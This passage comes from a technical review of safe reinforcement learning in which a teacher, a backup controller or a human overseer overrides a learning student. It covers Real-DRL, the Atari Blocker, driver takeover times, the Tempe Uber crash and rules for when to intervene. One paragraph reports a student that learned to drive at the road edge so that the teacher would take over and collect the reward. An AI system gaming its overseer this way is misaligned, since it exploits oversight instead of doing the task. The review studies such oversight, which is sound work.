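Here $\eta$ is the edge of the learning region, $\chi\eta$ the centre of the patch and $\theta$ half its width, all as fractions of the safety limit. The first condition keeps the takeover state inside the patch and the patch inside the safety limit. The second ensures that the teacher can return the system to the learning region despite model errors. In the second condition, $\alpha$ describes how fast the teacher reduces the distance to its target, and $\phi$ is a positive number the designer can choose.

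The cart-pole settings satisfy both conditions. With $\eta = 0.7$, $\theta = 0.5$ and $\chi = 0.3$, the patch extends to 0.71, just past the edge at 0.7, and the second condition is 0.81 < 0.96.

The settings printed for the two robots do not meet the conditions. For the real robot, $\eta$ is 0.6, $\theta$ is 0.3 and $\chi$ is 0.3. The patch ends at 48% of the limit, but the teacher takes over at 60%. For the simulated robot, the patch also ends too early, at 39%. Elsewhere the paper gives $\eta = 0.3$ for the real robot, but then the second condition fails (0.77 against 0.49). Mao and colleagues state that the conditions hold, so there may be a misprint.

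More generally, the matrix inequalities together require $\eta$ to be smaller than $\theta$, and none of the three experiments meets this requirement. It appears stricter than necessary, because it measures the student's last state from the centre of the whole region instead of from the teacher's target. The cart-pole's state is 0.49 from the target, so it would fit within 0.5. The proof may therefore be repairable, but as published it does not cover the experiments, so their results can only be treated as ordinary test results.

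### Two replay buffers

Dangerous situations are rare, so a student that samples its past at random seldom practises them. Real-DRL keeps the teacher's steps in one replay buffer and the student's own in another. Each time it trains, it decides how many samples to draw from the teacher's buffer according to how dangerous the present state is:

$$n_{\text{teacher}} = \min\bigl\{L,\; \lceil L\,(\rho_1 V(s) + \rho_2) \rceil\bigr\}$$

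$L$ is the batch size, and the brackets $\lceil\;\rceil$ mean rounding up. The rest of the batch comes from the student's buffer. The danger score $V(s)$ is again 0 at the centre and 1 on the surface of an ellipsoid, this time the largest one that fits within the safety limits. If $L = 5$, $\rho_1 = 1$ and $\rho_2 = 0$, then a score of 0.5 gives 2.5, which rounds up to 3 samples from the teacher and leaves 2 from the student. At a score of 1, all 5 come from the teacher.

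The settings in the experiments were very different from this example:

| Danger score | Example, batch of 5 | Cart-pole, batch of 512 | Simulated robot, batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% from the teacher | 10% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% | 6% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 6% |

On the cart-pole, the student trained only on the teacher's steps once the score reached 0.09, which is 30% of the way from the centre to the surface. On the simulated robot, the share hardly changed with danger, so the robot's results provide little evidence about the benefit of adjusting it.

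To test the rule on the cart-pole, Mao and colleagues built an environment in which 10% of the experience came from unusual conditions. After training, they switched off the teacher and tested students under those conditions from five starting states. Students trained with the rule stayed safer than students that drew from a single combined buffer. The paper shows this in plots of the motion and gives no failure rate. The comparison changed both the buffers and the sampling, so it cannot separate their effects.

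In another test, students that learned from the teacher's steps improved faster and more steadily, and earned more reward, than students that learned only from their own. After 50 episodes, about 17 minutes of simulated time, the teacher rarely had to step in.

### The robot experiments

Mao and colleagues tested Real-DRL on a physical four-legged robot, using the same change of speed as Cao and colleagues. The robot had to keep its height within 0.12 m and its forward speed within 0.6 m/s of the commanded values. A student trained in simulation with randomised friction and delays broke these limits, while Real-DRL kept to them. The team then added disturbances that the student had never encountered, including a kick, a sideways push, a sudden load of about 4 pounds on the robot's back and a computer fault that interrupted control. The robot remained safe under all three combinations of disturbances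 they tried.

In both robot studies, the researchers also switched off the teacher during the 20th episode, after about 300 seconds of learning. The student stayed safe by itself, which is encouraging, but a 15-second run is too short to reveal rare failures.

In the simulated test on rough, icy ground, the robot had to pass four waypoints. These are the results for Real-DRL, its teacher alone and the four systems that failed:

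| System | Waypoints reached | Result | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with a safety reward | 0 | Fell | – | – |
| Safety reward plus a built-in physical model | 1 | Collided | – | – |
| Run time assurance | 2 | Fell | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | 2 | Collided | – | – |
| Real-DRL's teacher alone | 4 | Finished | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | 4 | Finished | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

The teacher could finish the course without the student, so the table does not show that learning made the robot safer. Adding the student did cut completion time by 18% and energy use by 19%. Two of the failed systems also had backup controllers, but those relied on fixed physical models.

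### Acting less often

A dependable backup can also let a controller act less often, which saves computing power and communication. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) trained students to choose both a command and how long to hold it. Before executing each choice, the computer predicts the system's state at the end of that interval. If a critical angle would exceed a threshold, a backup controller supplies the command instead and holds it for the shortest permitted time. The threshold is set below the angle at which the backup would need more force than the motors can deliver.

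They compared the students with a classical rule that picks the longest interval for which a model predicts steady progress towards the target. These are the average intervals between actions:

| Simulated system | Classical rule | Student trained with overrides | Student trained without overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.202 s | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart-pole | 0.212 s | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
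| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 0.080 s | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

With overrides, the students waited 1.91, 1.45 and 3.51 times as long between actions as the classical rule. An ordinary controller acting at the same average rate, but at fixed intervals, lost control within about 2.4 seconds. The students succeeded by acting often when the system was unstable and waiting when it was near its target.

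Haroon and colleagues argue that hard overrides let a student commit to long intervals during training, whereas a student that faces only a penalty has to hedge. In their tests, students with an adjustable penalty instead of overrides waited 21 to 52% less and broke the safety condition in up to 35% of steps. The comparison in the last column is less clear because removing the overrides also removed their penalty.

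With the longer intervals, the students let the pendulum's angle and the positions of the cart and drone stray roughly 16 to 25 times as far as the classical rule did, by the study's measure of total deviation. They stayed within the safety limits, but the classical rule would be the better choice for a task that needs precision.

The study also includes a drone with 12 state variables whose backup controller was unsound. When the drone held the backup's command for the shortest permitted time, 0.04 s, errors in the linear model grew by about 19% per step instead of shrinking. The trained student never triggered an override in the tests, even when the drone's mass was 30% higher or lower than expected, so the tests provide evidence about the student but not about whether the teacher could have rescued it.

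### When the physical model is wrong

A backup controller, like any envelope, is only as good as its physical model. Mao and colleagues criticize earlier Simplex systems for keeping this model fixed while the ground changes.

One earlier attempt to deal with this problem, *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018), added a monitor that measures how far the system departs from its model. Large departures can trigger a switch, even inside the envelope, to a backup controller designed to tolerate them.

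On ground covered with random stones, a teacher with a fixed model could not keep the robot safe. Real-DRL's teacher, which uses a recalculated model, could, and it also withstood kicks. This was a video demonstration with no count of trials, but it fits the pattern in the waypoint test.

However, the recalculation only accounts for changes in the angles at which the robot's body is tilted. The robot's equations do not include the friction of the ground or the weight on its back, so a new sensor reading cannot correct for them, and they count as model error.

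When an error exceeds the bound, the teacher adds a compensating command. If the model predicts a forward speed of 0.3 m/s and the sensors measure 0.4 m/s, something outside the model has added 0.1 m/s, and the teacher tries to cancel the same push in the next step. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, and would enlarge the error.) The correction doesn't require knowing the cause, so the teacher can respond to ice, wind or a payload.

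The method assumes that the next error will resemble the last one. That is reasonable for a steady slope or load at 30 readings per second, but less so for the first moment of a kick. The method also works only in directions the motors can push, and feet on ice may not be able to deliver the commanded force. The proof shows that the teacher's ordinary command stays within the motors' limits, but it does not cover the extra command.

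A backup controller can sometimes keep a system stable even when its model is wrong. Haroon and colleagues tested their cart-pole with 30% less mass than the backup's design assumed. The system stayed stable, but the backup stepped in on 13.9% of steps and the average interval fell by 37%. Training with masses that varied by up to 40% removed this sensitivity with little downside. Such tests can establish how much error a particular teacher tolerates, but only for errors that someone has thought of beforehand.

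## Human overseers and their limits

Shields and backup controllers protect only against dangers that an engineer has specified in a formula or model. A human overseer, such as a driving instructor, can recognise dangers that no one has defined in advance. For this reason, Saunders and colleagues thought in 2017 that only human oversight could prevent every accident in complex real-world tasks. Their Atari experiment tested how much human time this oversight takes and whether software could learn to take it over.

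### Four and a half hours of watching

Two members of the team acted as the teacher. The student started each game with no experience, and the game ran slowly enough for a person to check every frame. The teacher blocked low paddle moves in Pong and shots at the player's own barriers in Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote that chases the player.

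After about 4.5 hours, the team paused the game and trained a neural network, called the *Blocker*, to imitate the teacher's decisions. The Blocker calculates a score from the screen image and the proposed action. If the score is above a threshold, the Blocker stops the action and substitutes a safe one. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so the threshold can start very low and rise only until the student can learn the game. The Blocker then oversaw the student for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

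Oversight prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the students still played well. In Road Runner, it cut the death rate fiftyfold to 0.0001 per frame, which still amounts to 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames.

The Blocker for Pong also stopped every catastrophe by students with different network designs and by one that used a different learning algorithm. It even stopped a student that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. A team could therefore pay for the human's time once and reuse the Blocker, at least when the danger is as simple as crossing a line on a screen.

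Road Runner was harder. An early Blocker kept the death rate low at first, but after 16 million frames the rate rose almost to the level without oversight, because the student had reached situations that the Blocker misjudged. The team then checked the 20,000 frames the Blocker had learned from and found a few mistakes in the human's labels. Correcting them took 20 minutes, and retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

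The Blocker had to keep running after the human stopped overseeing, because the student still proposed a catastrophic action about once in 100 episodes after it had mastered Pong. As learning continued, the probability the student gave to such an action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When the team switched learning off, the rate of attempts fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode. It fell to zero when they also made the student always choose its most probable action.

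### The cost of labels

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time their method would need for other tasks. The total time $C$ is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to label one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic actions the Blocker must learn from, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person has to check to find one of them. In Pong, the three values were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166:

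$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ s} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The value of $\rho$ was low because an untrained student attempts forbidden actions all the time. After about 200,000 frames, the student had learned to avoid them, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the human had started with a student that was already this careful, the calculation would have been

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 110 \text{ days}$$

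This estimate assumes that the person works day and night. In eight-hour shifts, teaching the Blocker a single boundary in Pong would take more than 330 working days. Labelling takes more of the person's time as the student becomes safer.

Faster labelling can't reduce the human's work enough. Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds per observation, and at that speed the careful student would still require 14 days of continuous human work. Using fewer examples would also be risky. Even if a Blocker catches all 120 new catastrophic actions in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5% (at 95% confidence).

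More varied dangers require even more of the overseer's time. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, the player can die by walking off a ledge. The team thought that a student might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that watching them would take a person at least a year. At the pace of the Pong experiment, it would take two and a half years.

The team suggested three remedies. The student could look for catastrophes early, while the human is there to block them, which would lower $\rho$. A classifier that learns from fewer examples would lower $N_{\text{cat}}$. The human could also take breaks while the student is far from danger, but the program that calls the human back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

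Later systems have mostly changed what the human has to do. In *human-gated imitation learning*, the student begins with a policy copied from demonstrations. A person watches the student and takes over when it makes a mistake, so nobody has to label every frame. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) collected about 2,200 such takeovers for a simulated motorway, 800 for a roundabout and 1,000 for a junction. Lin and colleagues use automated helpers, which leave the human even less to do.

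Some researchers use a program in place of the human teacher. Zhu and colleagues did this for a simulated humanoid robot because people found it too difficult to control. They note that most robotics research on learning from human preferences also uses a programmed judge to keep costs down. However, a programmed teacher does not have lapses of attention unless researchers program them in.

Dangers remain rare under each of these changes. A person who only has to take over must still watch for them and react in time when one appears.

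### How quickly people take over

Researchers who study automated cars measure *takeover time*, which usually runs from the car's request for help to the driver's first deliberate input. An input typically counts as deliberate if the driver turns the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases, which found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

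Drivers were faster in 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds. They warn that driving simulator results may differ substantially from those in real cars.

Traffic, other activities and the type of warning all affect the time. These are some of the averages that Liang and colleagues list, with the standard deviation as a measure of how much drivers differed:

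| Situation | Average takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, light traffic, no other activity | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Urgent, dense traffic, no other activity | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| Urgent, watching a video, visual warning | 2.42 s | 1.09 s |
| Urgent, watching a video, warning by light, sound and vibration | 1.95 s | 1.07 s |
| Not urgent, reading, younger drivers | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
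| Not urgent, reading, older drivers | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |

The first two rows are for younger drivers. The rows come from three studies, so small differences between them may reflect the experiments more than the drivers.

Driver response times have a long tail of slow responses, so a designer who relies on the average will leave many people too little time. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. If the system instead warns everyone very early, drivers may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. For the car approaching a queue at 20 m/s, a delay of 2.72 seconds moves the edge of the safety envelope from 40 m to about 94 m.

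Driver takeover times are measured from a warning to the driver's first input. A person overseeing a learning system may take longer to correct a problem, because they often have to notice it without a warning and their first input may be wrong. But an attentive person may also anticipate the problem and act before any alarm would have sounded.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, studied how drivers take over after the warning. They recorded 1,312 takeovers by 41 young drivers in a full-size simulator. The car was travelling at 100 km/h towards roadworks in its lane, and the driver had to slow down and move into the traffic on the right. Warnings came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds in advance. Before the warning, the driver had been watching the road or a video, playing a phone game, or reading a book.

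For one test, Sun and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, which they say was 57.3% of all such cases. This implies that about 350 takeovers, or 27% of the total, ended in a collision. Taking control therefore did not reliably prevent a crash, even with several seconds' notice.

They aimed to predict these failures early enough for the car to help. They modelled a driver who misjudges distances, reacts strongly to objects that rapidly grow larger in view, and acts after a delay. The computer runs 20 versions of this driver with different limitations, checks which ones best match the real driver's last half second, and simulates the next three seconds. It predicted 80.5% of the 200 collisions at least one second ahead. A model of an ideal driver predicted 12%, and assuming constant speed and direction predicted 19.5%. Since every test case ended in a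 collision, the comparison does not measure how often the model would raise a false alarm.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Experimental software was driving, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The software corresponds to the student and the operator to the teacher, although the software was not learning during the drive.

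The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline based on the car's own data and on video of the operator:

| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down at her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
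| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Changes the classification several times and discards her earlier movements each time | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Begins to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. Under Uber's procedures, operators were supposed to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal.

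Uber had built in the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software gave no warning during that second, since the design relied on the operator having already noticed the danger. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to stop. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s and, according to the police, could brake at about 9 m/s², so it needed 22 m to stop once the brakes were applied. Including the distance travelled during a takeover time of 2.72 seconds, it needed 77 m. The car was still about 80 m away 4.2 seconds before the impact. This calculation ignores how well a driver could see the woman in the dark, but the NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator could likely have avoided the crash or made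 it less severe.

The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They described her long distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people who supervise a machine that usually works stop paying close attention. She had been supervising the software for about 19 minutes and was on her second lap of the same route. The ratio $\rho$ in the labour formula also matters here, because the teacher of a safer student has longer stretches in which nothing happens.

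The NTSB also criticised Uber. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one less than five months before the crash, while General Motors' Cruise used two. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

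*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to monitor high-risk AI systems, override their output and stop them in a safe state, while remaining aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law.

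### Learning from late corrections

A late override can prevent a crash but still teach the student poorly. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the teacher waits until the last moment, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

One experiment tested the effect of delayed intervention on a simulated humanoid, using a trained expert policy as the teacher. The student learned from three equal-sized sets of corrections that differed in how late the teacher had stepped in. It earned an average reward of 4,165 after learning from prompt corrections, 3,714 with a moderate delay and 3,343 with a long one. With the long delay, its runs ended early about three times as often as with prompt corrections.

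In their model of a late teacher, every action has a cost $c$ that measures how bad it is. The teacher takes over when the costs of the last $w$ steps add up to more than a tolerance $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c(s_i, a_i) > \alpha$$

Suppose a car is drifting towards the edge of the road and each step of drift costs 0.1. A teacher with a tolerance of 0.5 takes over at the sixth step, while one with a tolerance of 2 waits until the twenty-first. The second teacher shows how to get back from the edge, but never how to correct a small drift.

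Zhu and colleagues ask the teacher to rate each delay afterwards on a scale of four:

1. The student made a minor mistake.
2. It made a serious mistake that would have led to a crash within 10 steps.
3. It was about to crash.
4. It had crashed already, or the teacher could no longer prevent it.

The system treats the rating as the tolerance and uses it to compare stretches of driving. If a level 3 override ended one stretch, its total cost must have been more than 3. If another stretch passed without an override at a tolerance of 2, its cost was at most 2, so the first stretch was worse. If the first stretch instead ended with a level 2 override and the second passed at a tolerance of 3, the system can't tell which was worse, because a cost above 2 may or may not be greater than a cost of up to 3.

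A neural network learns from many such comparisons to estimate the cost of each action. It also trains on the teacher's own actions with random changes added, for which the target cost is the size of the change. The student then learns to copy the teacher wherever the teacher acted and to keep the estimated cost low everywhere.

People supervised the student in the three driving tasks. They were often late without being asked to be. Sometimes they failed to react in time, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing and waited to see if the student would recover. The table shows the share of test runs that ended in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of it:

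| Method | Motorway | Roundabout | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the corrections | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Also treats the steps before an override as bad | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Takes the delay into account | 34% | 24% | 40% |

The second method failed on the motorway because it treats behaviour as good if no override follows soon afterwards. When the teacher is slow to override, this means treating a lot of dangerous driving as good.

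Taking the delay into account helped most on the motorway, where the team had also collected the most overrides. At the junction, the improvement was not much larger than the variation between results. The ratings also have to be fairly accurate. When the team replaced them with the level of delay it had asked the teacher to aim for, the failure rate on the motorway rose from 34% to 58%. The 34% rate was the lowest of the three methods, but it is still high enough that the student needs a teacher.

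### When the correction itself is poor

Correcting a robot arm with a hand controller is fairly easy, but correcting a humanoid robot is much harder because the operator has to match the position of its whole body, including its fingers, without feeling what it touches. *ROVE* (2026), a study by XPENG Robotics and three universities, examines what happens when such corrections are clumsy.

A robot had to put bread into a toaster and erase marks from a whiteboard. When it was close to failing, a supervisor paused it. An operator with a virtual reality headset and motion-capture equipment then copied the robot's posture as closely as possible and took control. Even skilled operators often hesitated at first, pulled the hand back or needed time to adapt to the robot's position. The pause gave them time to prepare, which a driver taking over a moving car would not have.

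The team first trained a student to copy everything the operators did after taking over. This student performed worse on both tasks than one trained only on the original demonstrations, and it had often picked up the operators' hesitation.

The ROVE method estimates the value of each part of a recording. Each step subtracts one point, and a penalty of 500 points applies when the operator has finished adapting and begins to make progress. The method therefore counts the operator's clumsy phase as part of the robot's failure, and only what follows as recovery.

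The method also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones when it estimates what is possible from a given state. Suppose one recovery from a certain state took 100 steps and another took 300, so their values are −100 and −300. The ordinary average is −200. If better outcomes get a weight of 0.9 and worse ones 0.1, the estimate $m$ satisfies

$$0.9\,(-100 - m) = 0.1\,(m + 300)$$

which gives $m = -120$. A slow recovery worth −180 is better than the average but well below this stricter estimate. The system labels the best 30% of actions as good and the rest as bad. It trains the student on both groups, and when the robot acts, steers it towards the kind of action labelled good.

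Over three rounds of practice and correction, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% with the toaster. These are large improvements, though the tests had only 20 attempts on the whiteboard and 30 with the toaster. The evidence on where to place the penalty is weaker. With otherwise identical settings, moving it to the start of the takeover lowered success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%, a difference of three attempts out of 20.

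### Overrides for reasons of taste

People also take over when nothing is wrong. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) studied a cruise control that uses map data to choose its speed for bends and speed limits. In a simulator, 43 people drove the same 4.5 km rural route several times. The system could handle every situation in the test, yet drivers using the standard version overrode or adjusted it for 54.68% of the time. They wanted, for example, to take a bend faster or slow down later before a village.

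An adaptive version learns from these interventions after each drive, allowing for drivers' tendencies to react late and to overreact. To compensate for lateness, it extends each pedal intervention backwards by half its length, up to three seconds. If a driver accelerated between 100 m and 140 m along the road, the new speed profile begins to change at 80 m. To compensate for overreaction, it then averages the driver's speed with its own. If the system would have driven at 80 km/h and the driver chose 90, its target speed next time is about 85.

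With the adaptive version, the share of time under intervention fell to 22.97%, and 34 of the 43 drivers rated it better overall. Everyone tried the standard version first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Some drivers disliked that the car did not explain its behaviour. For example, it could display a limit of 70 km/h but drive faster because of something they had done on an earlier lap.

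Such overrides can mislead a student that is supposed to learn safety. If the student treats every override as a sign of danger, it will learn to avoid speeds that were safe, but if it simply copies the driver, it may learn to break the speed limit. Which mistake it makes depends on how the designer interprets a correction.

The adaptive version also learned from drivers' accidental interventions, and drivers found it irritating and difficult to undo the result. Schwager and colleagues propose automatically classifying the reason for each intervention and learning only from interventions that a driver repeats at the same place over several drives. This makes sense for matters of taste, but if an override prevented a collision, waiting for a repeat would expose the driver to the same danger again.

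## When the teacher should step in

People override a car for many reasons, but a program acting as the teacher needs an explicit rule for when to intervene. Backup controllers take over at the edge of a region that engineers derived from a physical model. A trained expert policy has no such region, so its designer must base the rule on something else, such as the probability the policy assigns to each action or its estimate of the return.

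The choice of rule matters most when student and teacher disagree and nobody is in danger. In an example from Xue and colleagues, the student proposes to overtake a slow car, while a cautious teacher would stay behind it. If the teacher overrides the student every time they disagree, the student never passes the car and never learns that passing would get it to its destination sooner.

### The person decides

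The oldest rule leaves the decision to a human teacher:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{teacher}} & \text{if } I(s, a_{\text{student}}) = 1 \\ a_{\text{student}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $I$ is 1 whenever the person takes over. Nobody can write a formula for $I$, because it depends on the person's judgement. That judgement helps in the overtaking example, where the person can check that the next lane is clear and let the student overtake.

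In 2021, Peng and colleagues had one staff member supervise a student on a single map in a driving simulator. After 15,000 steps, about 50 minutes of driving, the student reached its destination without help in 90% of test drives. It had caused about 6 collisions during training. A student that learned alone under a cost limit eventually reached its destination in 94% of test drives, but needed 185,000 steps and caused about 450 collisions.

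The person drove for only a small part of those 50 minutes but had to watch the whole time. The rule fails when the person looks away, as the operator did in Tempe, and it takes far more of the person's time when training lasts days instead of minutes.

### Overriding unlikely actions

For most of their experiments, Peng and colleagues used a program as the teacher. Their method, Expert Guided Policy Optimization, overrides the student when the expert policy would rarely choose the same action:

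$$\text{override if } \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_{\text{student}} \mid s) < \eta$$

Suppose that, behind a slowing car, the expert brakes with probability 0.70, holds its speed with probability 0.28 and accelerates with probability 0.02. With $\eta = 0.05$, the expert lets the student brake or hold its speed, but overrides the student if it accelerates.

The rule protects the student because a good expert rarely does anything dangerous. If the expert acts unsafely at most once in 10,000 steps in any state, it cannot give a particular unsafe action a probability of 5%, so no such action passes the test. Some risk remains, because the expert makes mistakes too and because the student's accepted actions may lead to harder situations. Peng and colleagues bound the expected number of unsafe steps, discounted like a return, by

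$$\frac{u}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K\right)$$

where $u$ is the expert's rate of unsafe actions and $K$ is the size of the largest set of actions the rule accepts. With $u = 0.0001$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $K = 1$, the bound is 1.2. The corresponding bound for the expert driving alone is 0.01, so the theorem allows the pair to be 120 times as risky.

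The proof also has a gap when actions are continuous, as steering is. It assumes that the student's probability density never exceeds 1. A student that nearly always steers within a very narrow range has a density well above 1 there, and if that range is unsafe, the bound can fail. The experiments used continuous steering, so the evidence for the method comes from their results rather than the theorem.

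Those results were good. The team trained the student for about 11 hours of simulated driving on 100 road scenes and tested it without the expert on 50 new ones:

| Policy | Reached the destination | Collisions per drive |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| Student with expert overrides | 85% | 0.56 |
| Student with a cost limit and no teacher | 65% | 2.21 |
| Copy of the expert | 57% | 0.13 |

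The copy had the fewest collisions partly because it crawled along at 15 km/h, while the student with overrides averaged 27.5 km/h.

In another test, the expert stepped in when the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, and the success rate was only 57%. Peng and colleagues conclude that hand-written rules cannot cover every dangerous situation. However, their distance rule ignored speed, so it was a poor substitute for a safety envelope, and the test provides little evidence about rules based on a proper envelope.

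The method also needs a limit on overrides. Without one, the student learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, since the teacher would then take over and earn the reward. When the student had to drive alone, it never reached its destination. The full method therefore adds a penalty that rises when the teacher intervenes on more than 20 steps in a drive.

A higher $\eta$ tightens the expert's control, but above 0.05 the student performed worse as $\eta$ rose because it had less freedom to explore. Students also had more collisions during training and earned lower returns afterwards when their experts reached the destination in only 60% or 30% of drives.

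### Judging an action by its consequences

In the overtaking example, a cautious expert gives pulling out a low probability, so it overrides the student every time. Xue and colleagues (2023) propose a rule called Teacher-Student Shared Control, which compares expected returns instead:

$$\text{override if } V^{\text{teacher}}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{student}}}\bigl[Q^{\text{teacher}}(s,a)\bigr] > \varepsilon$$

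$V^{\text{teacher}}(s)$ is the expected return if the teacher is in control from state $s$ on. The other term is the expected return if the student chooses one action and the teacher is in control after that. The teacher steps in only if letting the student choose this action would lower the expected return by more than $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the teacher would get a return of 50 by following the slow car. If the student first moves slightly to the left and the teacher then takes over for good, the return might be 49.95. The loss of 0.05 is below a threshold of 0.1, so the rule lets the student continue. The rule repeats the comparison at the next step from the car's new position. The student can therefore complete a manoeuvre that the teacher would never have begun, as long as no single step appears to lower the return by more than the threshold.

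Small losses can add up, which determines what the rule guarantees. Writing $J$ for the expected return of a policy, Xue and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{teacher}}) - \frac{(1-b)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $b$ is the intervention rate, weighted towards states in which the two policies differ most. With $b = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most

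$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.01} = 8$$

The reasoning is that discounting makes an endless drive count as 100 full steps, and the student controls 80 of them and can lose up to 0.1 on each. This argument works if $b$ is the plain share of discounted steps on which the teacher intervenes, but the proof doesn't justify using the weighted rate. The paper's appendix restates the bound without the factor $1-b$. That version is sound and allows a loss of up to 10.

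For comparison, they also analyse a rule based on actions. It is slightly different from the one Peng and colleagues use, because it checks whether the student would be likely to choose the teacher's actions:

$$\text{override if } \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{teacher}}}\bigl[\log \pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid s)\bigr] < \varepsilon$$

The guarantee for this rule is

$$\bigl|J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) - J(\pi_{\text{teacher}})\bigr| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-b)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{H - \varepsilon}$$

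where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step and $H$ measures how random the teacher's choices are. (The theorem in the paper has a misprint. Its middle term shows the teacher's return where the mixed policy's return belongs, as the proof makes clear.)

The squared term makes this bound very loose. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $H - \varepsilon = 0.01$ and the other numbers as before, it allows a difference of about 1,130, although no policy can earn more than 100. Xue and colleagues interpret the upper half of the bound as a ceiling that a weak teacher places on the student. The overtaking example and the experiments are better evidence for that claim, because a ceiling of 1,130 doesn't restrict the student at all.

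### Experiments with weak teachers

Xue and colleagues obtained teachers of different quality by saving a driving policy at three stages of training. Under the value rule, students reached about the same performance with all three teachers within 200,000 steps. Students did much worse with the medium and weak teachers under both the method of Peng and colleagues and an older rule, Importance Advising. Under Importance Advising, the teacher steps in wherever its estimates for the best and worst actions are far apart, whatever the student proposes.

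These methods differ in more than their rules, but Xue and colleagues also tested an action-based rule in their own system, leaving the rest unchanged. The student performed poorly, which suggests that the rule was the cause.

A nearly deterministic teacher causes particular trouble for the action-based method. Such a teacher gives a low probability to every action except the one it is most likely to choose, so it overrides the student even when their steering differs only slightly. In the team's tests with such a teacher, the method of Peng and colleagues did very poorly. However, it did best at balancing a simulated pendulum, where there is only one control and the right action is never far from the teacher's.

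The value rule has its own drawbacks. It needs a reward, and the computer first has to learn what the teacher's actions are worth. The teacher therefore drives for 50,000 steps with random disturbances added to its commands, which would itself be risky on a real car. Ten networks then estimate the values, and the teacher also takes over when their estimates differ widely, since this suggests that the car is in an unfamiliar situation.

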